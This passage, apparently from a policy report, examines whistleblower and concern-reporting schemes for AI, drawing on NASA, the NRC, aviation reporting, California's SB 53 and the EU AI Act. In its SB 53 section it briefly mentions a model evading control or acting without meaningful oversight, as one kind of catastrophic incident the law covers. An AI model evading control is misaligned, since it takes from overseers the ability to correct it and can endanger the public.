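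The Commission's powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began only in August 2026, so the two routes to the AI Office have had little time to build a record. Campaigners can also use older rights, such as the citizens' initiative. On 6 October 2026 the Commission registered one on "Sovereign AI Governance", which now needs a million signatures.

Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a more direct route in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), based on software security, where companies invite outsiders to report weaknesses. Researchers would describe a flaw on a standard form and follow agreed rules of conduct. Companies would run programmes to receive and answer the reports, and would promise not to sue or ban people who had tested their models in good faith. A central body would pass each report to every developer whose models might share the flaw.

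This would suit the engineer better than any of the other rights because she wouldn't need an organisation behind her or a broken rule to report, and suppliers whose agents also keep passwords would hear about the problem. But the suppliers would still judge complaints about themselves, a stronger form of the NRC's weakness. They would also choose which flaws the programme covered. When OpenAI began paying for reports of security weaknesses in 2023, it excluded problems with what its models said.

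Software security has a partial remedy for this. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw and then publishes the details. The company still judges its own product, but it can't keep the report secret by ignoring it. Publication is riskier when the flaw would help someone build a weapon, so a company and a researcher might have to send such a report to a government institute instead of publishing it.

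### Flooding and capture

The older schemes give little support to the fear of being overwhelmed, which often leads institutions to resist such rights. The NRC received about ten petitions a year, and its *2.206 Petition Documents* listed only two under consideration in July 2025. Some staff told the auditors that they had spent more than 150 hours on a single petition. Even if every petition took 150 hours, ten a year would need 1,500 hours, less than one full-time post. The Inspection Panel's *Agility and Resilience During Change* reports that the Panel handled eight new complaints in its 2025 financial year. The law professor Alberto Alemanno told Euronews (2025) that citizens' initiatives were "little known and underused".

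But these figures come from schemes in which a complaint took some effort to write. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws after receiving too many worthless ones written with AI. A standards committee that promised to answer every letter could have the same problem, and overloaded readers tend to favour familiar suggestions over new ones. Offering no reward and asking for evidence that a stranger can quickly check would each deter some worthless submissions.

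The fear of capture is better founded, because organised groups do dominate some of these rights. Public-sector unions started Right2Water, according to the Green European Journal's *The success story of the Right2Water European Citizens’ Initiative*, and more than 170 organisations backed End the Cage Age. *Which?*, by the law firm RPC, warned that financial companies would worry if more activist bodies gained the right to make super-complaints, since it is hard to tell a consumer champion from a lobbyist.

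Money matters less to a campaign's success than one might expect. According to the ECI Forum's *European Citizens’ Initiative* (2026), the 14 successful campaigns reported funding of between nothing and €2.2 million, and five reported less than €25,000. One campaign that failed had raised more than €730,000. The figures may understate the resources of the poorer campaigns, because a union or charity that lends its staff and mailing list can save a campaign a great deal of money.

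An organised group that uses one of these rights gets an answer, but the institution can still refuse its request. This mainly disadvantages other people waiting for attention. A committee could limit how many questions each organisation may submit in a year and reserve some places for individuals. Article 89 of the AI Act instead gives the right to complain only to companies, many of which depend on the model makers they would be complaining about.

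## How well protected reporting and organised dissent have worked

Employees often learn of a danger before any outsider could. Suppose that months before the water-company engineer noticed that the agent kept old passwords, a junior tester at its supplier had noticed the same thing. He works near the people who could fix the problem, but he has no seat on the company's review board and can't put an item on its agenda. He can tell his manager, use a confidential channel, record a formal disagreement or keep quiet.

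### Why employees keep quiet

Many employees act on beliefs about speaking up that they have never tested. Detert and Edmondson (2011) examined these beliefs in four studies in *Implicit Voice Theories*. They interviewed staff at a large corporation, surveyed people elsewhere to see whether they held the same beliefs, and developed questionnaires to measure five of the beliefs. The five are that a boss will take criticism of a procedure personally, that nobody should raise a problem without solid data or a solution, that it is wrong to go over the boss's head, that it is wrong to embarrass the boss in front of others, and that speaking up damages careers. These beliefs helped to explain silence even after the researchers allowed for other known causes.

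Two researchers quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* say that people who keep quiet sometimes feel no intense fear, only a sense that speaking up would be inappropriate. A promise of protection does little for an employee who stays quiet because he thinks it improper to bypass his manager. In an earlier article on a high-technology company, they reported that about half the staff thought it unsafe to speak up, although the company had an ombudsman and grievance procedures.

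These surveys pick up some concerns that a search for letters and memos would miss, but they rely on people's reports of their own silence and can't show whether the unspoken concerns were sound.

An employee deciding whether to speak up also has to weigh the chance that managers will review his report, along with the risk of retaliation. In the earlier screening example, a review of the password problem was worth €60,000 on average. Suppose the tester sees a 20 per cent chance that speaking up will cost him €50,000 in pay, an expected cost of €10,000. A law that reduced the chance to 2 per cent would cut the expected cost to €1,000. But if he believes managers review only one report in ten, his warning is worth €6,000 on average, and all of that benefit goes to other people. He has more reason to take the remaining risk if somebody is obliged to consider his report.

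### Whose suggestions managers accept

Employees are partly right about how managers react. *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (Burris, 2012) compared challenging suggestions, which would change an accepted policy or practice, with supportive ones, which defend it. Its first study surveyed 281 restaurant managers and their supervisors (Institute for PR, *Upward Communication*), and two experiments followed. Managers rated people who made challenging suggestions as worse performers and were less likely to endorse their ideas. The experiments matter because, in a survey of real restaurants, the people who complain most might also be worse at their jobs.

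A good relationship with a manager may not do much to get concerns raised or accepted. The University of Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee-manager relationships, study shows* reports that employees close to their managers did not raise more concerns, and that the managers were not more receptive, although the researchers had expected both.

An employee whose idea gets past his own manager may then have it judged by people from another part of the company. Reitzig and Sorenson (2013), in *Biases in the selection stage of bottom‐up strategy formulation*, found that evaluators at a large consumer goods multinational favoured innovation proposals from people in their own division and facility, especially if the evaluators' unit was small or had high status. By contrast, the medical reviewers in Boudreau and colleagues' experiment, who did not know who had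 written the proposals, were harsher on those close to their own field. Evaluators may therefore favour their colleagues rather than the subjects they know best.

Keum and See argued that hierarchy makes people worse at producing ideas but can make them better at selecting them, because it limits their tendency to promote their own. For a company, this suggests encouraging everyone to raise concerns but leaving the choice among them to somebody who raised none of them and doesn't manage the people who did.

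### The night before *Challenger*

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. Rubber seals in the boosters had leaked worst on the coldest previous launch, when the seals were at 53°F (12°C), and the engineers expected them to be at about 29°F (−2°C) this time.

NASA managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters, attacked the engineers' reasoning against launching. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, and during it one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then approved the launch over their engineers' objections. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven astronauts died.

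Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, told the presidential commission on the Challenger accident that the meeting the night before the launch had reversed the usual burden of proof. Thiokol normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that night it had to prove that this one was unsafe. Launching became the default, as release might for an AI model whose danger is not on the company's list of risks.

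The engineers' charts couldn't prove that cold made the seals leak, partly because the seals had also leaked on an earlier launch at 75°F. The commission later looked at every earlier flight, including those without damage. The seals had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or colder, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or warmer. Nobody had made that comparison before the launch. Decision-makers who demand solid data can therefore reject a sound warning, even when people are brave enough to give it.

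In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that engineers and managers had together accepted a little more seal damage after each flight, a process she called the normalization of deviance. She rejected the popular account that managers knowingly broke the rules to keep to a schedule. By 1986, engineers who warned about the seals had to overturn years of official decisions, and NASA's culture required quantitative evidence to do so. Her account makes interested exclusion a weaker explanation but doesn't rule it out, since the commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position "to accommodate a major customer".

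Thiokol and Marshall considered the engineers' concern and rejected it. Marshall's managers did not pass it on to the officials who made the final launch decision, so at that level it was a nondecision. The commission thought it highly unlikely that those officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

### Formal dissent after *Columbia*

In 2003 a second shuttle, *Columbia*, broke up on its way back to Earth because a piece of foam had damaged its wing during launch. Engineers had asked for photographs of the wing in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. The accident investigation board found that the engineers again had to prove the situation was unsafe, and this time they needed the photographs to do it.

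NASA then set up an engineering and safety centre that could examine problems independently of the projects. NASA also gave senior engineers and safety officers a line of authority separate from the project managers' and wrote a procedure for dissent. Someone who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or raise a formal dissent. When time permits, both sides write down the facts they agree on and their reasons for disagreeing, and the dispute goes to the next level up. It can go as far as the head of the agency.

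In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its chief safety officer advised against the next flight of the shuttle *Discovery* because foam might still come off the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, the head of NASA, overruled them. They did not appeal, partly because the crew could have sheltered on the space station if the shuttle had been damaged. *Discovery*'s safe return doesn't prove that Griffin was right, but he knew of the objection before he decided, unlike the officials who launched *Challenger*.

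### A confidential channel for pilots

NASA also runs the best-known reporting scheme in any safety field, although not for its own staff. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the ground. That airline had warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn pilots at other airlines.

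The US Federal Aviation Administration first tried to collect such reports itself. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the work in 1976. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System accepts reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics. Staff remove anything that could identify the person who filed the report and return the part of the form that carries their name.

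The FAA promises not to use the reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. It also waives the penalty for a violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, did not commit it deliberately and has had no violation in the previous five years. The FAA can still record that a violation took place.

By the 2020s the system had received about two million reports, with around 100,000 arriving in a busy year. The NRC received about ten public petitions a year, which give no such benefit to the petitioner. NASA's analysts read every report, study some in more depth and send alerts to the FAA, airports or manufacturers, but they cannot order anyone to fix a problem.

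The number of reports shows that people trust NASA's reporting system, but immunity also attracts pilots who have made a small mistake and fear that somebody noticed. The reports therefore can't show how common a problem is. Because reports are anonymous, NASA can't ask a pilot further questions or explain what came of the report once it has returned the part of the form with the pilot's name.

An AI reporting scheme could copy the independent operator and confidentiality of aviation's scheme more easily than its immunity. The FAA can waive penalties because it imposes them. Employees of an AI company mostly fear their employer, and a regulator can't promise on the company's behalf that they won't lose a bonus or a promotion for reporting.

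### Differing opinions at the nuclear regulator

Since 1980, the NRC has had a formal programme for staff who disagree with an official position. An employee writes a "differing professional opinion", and a panel of people who did not work on the disputed decision reviews it. The employee can suggest names for one place on the panel. A senior manager then issues a written decision, which the employee can appeal. A differing opinion therefore has to lead to a decision, unlike a report to NASA's aviation scheme.

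Michael Peck, a former resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the programme in 2013 to argue that the plant no longer met the terms of its licence after geologists found a new earthquake fault nearby. A panel disagreed, and he lost his appeal in 2014. Peck got a hearing and written reasons, much more than most of the outsiders in earlier cases got.

Surveys of NRC staff are less encouraging. In a 2002 survey commissioned by the agency's inspector general, only just over half of employees felt it was safe to speak up. A 2018 internal study of reprisals recorded complaints from staff who thought dissent had hurt their careers. That belief can keep others from filing dissents, although it doesn't prove that managers punished anyone. In 2016, instead of filing internally, seven NRC engineers petitioned their own agency as private citizens over a weakness in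 reactors' electrical systems, using the public petition process under section 2.206.

The programme also has the weakness petitioners complained of, because the agency that took the disputed position makes the final decision. An independent panel reduces this problem only if managers usually follow its advice or have to explain why they did not.

### Assigned critics and sincere dissenters

A committee that hears no dissent can appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the favoured plan whether or not he believes the argument. The role protects him because everyone knows that arguing against the plan is his job.

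In 1990, the management researcher Charles Schwenk combined the results of laboratory experiments on devil's advocacy. People who received an expert's plan with a devil's advocate's criticism of it made better decisions than those who received only the plan. Schwenk found no reliable advantage over the plan alone for dialectical inquiry, a more elaborate method in which someone builds a second plan on opposite assumptions and the two sides debate.

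In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues ran experiments in which small groups faced a lone dissenter, who either held the minority view or had been told to argue for it as a devil's advocate. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better ideas. Members who faced a devil's advocate tended to think of further arguments for what they already believed. In 2002 the psychologist Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues likewise found that groups with real disagreement searched for information in a less one-sided way than groups with an assigned critic.

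These findings don't contradict Schwenk's, because he compared an assigned critic with no critic. All of them come from short discussions in which nobody's career was at stake, so they are weak evidence about whether a sincere dissenter would last a year on a company's review board. A board could still use them. If it knows that the tester objects to a release, it should invite him to make the case himself instead of asking a colleague to argue it for him. An assigned critic is better than nothing when the board knows of no objection, though the critic can't supply a fact that only the tester has noticed.

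### What California's law protects

Employees of AI companies have had to worry about contracts as well as unwritten rules. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

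California addressed part of this complaint with SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models that the governor signed in September 2025. It forbids developers to punish or silence a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. Protected reports can go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, the employee's superiors or a colleague with authority to investigate.

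The conditions for protection are narrow. Covered employees must have jobs that include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a salesman who overhears something alarming doesn't qualify. A catastrophic risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. That incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, a cyber-attack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful oversight, or a model that evades control. The supplier's tester would almost certainly fail this condition, and his employer may not have trained a large enough model to fall under the law. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards.

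Covered employees can also report a breach of the law's other rules, however small the danger. One rule requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. An employee who reports that the company skipped a test it had promised to run is therefore protected, but one who reports that the framework leaves out an important danger is protected only if that danger is catastrophic. This makes the law much better for holding a company to its existing agenda than for adding to it. Employees outside the covered group still have an older right under California law to report legal violations.

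The law makes retaliation easier to prove. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said it fired her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. The shifted burden would help someone in her position only if the original concern qualified for protection, and an objection about child safety might well fall short of the catastrophic threshold. It might not help the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October either, since an outside evaluator is not among those who can receive a protected report.

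Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. They have to update the employee who made the report every month on the investigation and any action taken, and share reports and responses every quarter with officers and directors, except those the report accuses. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) credited the law with recognising the need for a secure channel and requiring notices that tell staff their rights. The quarterly rule would have mattered at NASA in 1986, because it makes it harder for middle managers to settle a concern without telling their superiors. But the law doesn't require directors to discuss the reports or decide anything.

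California's Office of Emergency Services must by law review the incident reports that developers send, but it can choose whether to review those from the public.

### Reporting breaches of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Office has opened a confidential reporting channel. People with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models can use it to report harmful practices or breaches of the AI Act in any EU language, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. They can stay anonymous and still answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, whereas NASA's analysts can't ask a pilot more questions after they return the pilot's name. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, explains that complaints under Article 85, the route open to the water-company engineer, are not anonymous.

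The tool also comes with deadlines. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* reports that the AI Office will tell whistleblowers within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances, what it has done about their reports. The office must therefore reply, but it may say that it will take no action.

Article 87 of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87* reproduces, applies the EU's general Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive's ban on retaliation has automatically covered these reports only since 2 August 2026. Before then, eucrim notes, people who used the tool relied mainly on confidentiality for protection.

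The directive protects more routes than SB 53 does. It requires authorities to follow up reports diligently, and in some circumstances it lets people go public if they have reported a breach and nobody has taken appropriate action in time. It still covers only breaches of law, not dangers in general. The Act's duty to assess systemic risks partly makes up for this, because an employee could report a company's failure to assess one. But if the company had considered the risk and reasonably concluded that it was not systemic, there might be no breach to report.

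### Proposals in Congress

No US federal law yet specifically protects AI whistleblowers. Sayidali and colleagues think the strongest proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would protect warnings about a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the danger is legal and far below California's threshold. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill and extended it to contractors. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions.

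A tester who could show that kept passwords endangered a water supply would have a better case under the wording of Grassley's bill than under California's SB 53. Like SB 53, the bill mainly restricts what an employer may do to the employee. It would not require the official who receives the warning to investigate it.

Whistleblower protection has also had to compete for space on the Senate's agenda. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups wrote to Senate leaders setting out the least they would accept in a federal law: binding standards, independent audits and room for stronger state laws (ARI 2026). They listed whistleblower protections separately, among other measures that "deserve Congress's attention". The groups were sympathetic to these protections but had to choose which measures to prioritise, as Carpenter's disarmament organisations did.

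That month Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were also working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models but override state AI laws. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so such a law could, depending on its wording, remove the state's protections without replacing them.

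### What companies promise

Company policies can cover concerns that the law leaves out. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, and in the summer of 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that no other leading developer had published its policy in full. Staff at the other companies could presumably read their own employer's policy, but outsiders could not compare the policies or notice when a company weakened one.

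In its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, Anthropic promised an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board for complaints about the official in charge. It also said it would investigate reported breaches. This gave the company a duty to consider concerns, but only those about breaches of rules it had already written.

| | Concerns it covers | What the recipient must do |
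|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of the law | Large developers send monthly updates and share reports with directors |
| EU channel and directive | Breaches of the AI Act | Follow up and give feedback, normally within three months |
| Grassley's bill | Substantial and specific danger, or a breach of law | No duty to act on the warning |
| Anthropic's 2024 policy | Breaches of the policy | Investigate |
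| NRC differing opinions | Disagreement with an official position | Review it and decide in writing |

The NRC's programme is the only one in the table that lets an employee challenge a lawful decision simply because he thinks it is wrong and guarantees him a ruling. An AI company could adopt the same rule for its safety framework. The tester would write down why kept passwords belong among the dangers the company tracks, people outside his line of management would review the argument, and the board would receive both his objection and their answer.

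Nobody can yet say how often the AI channels change anything. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymised totals each year on the employee reports the office has reviewed. The law doesn't require the totals to show how many concerns led a company to change its plans, and they will leave out reports that employees made only inside the company.
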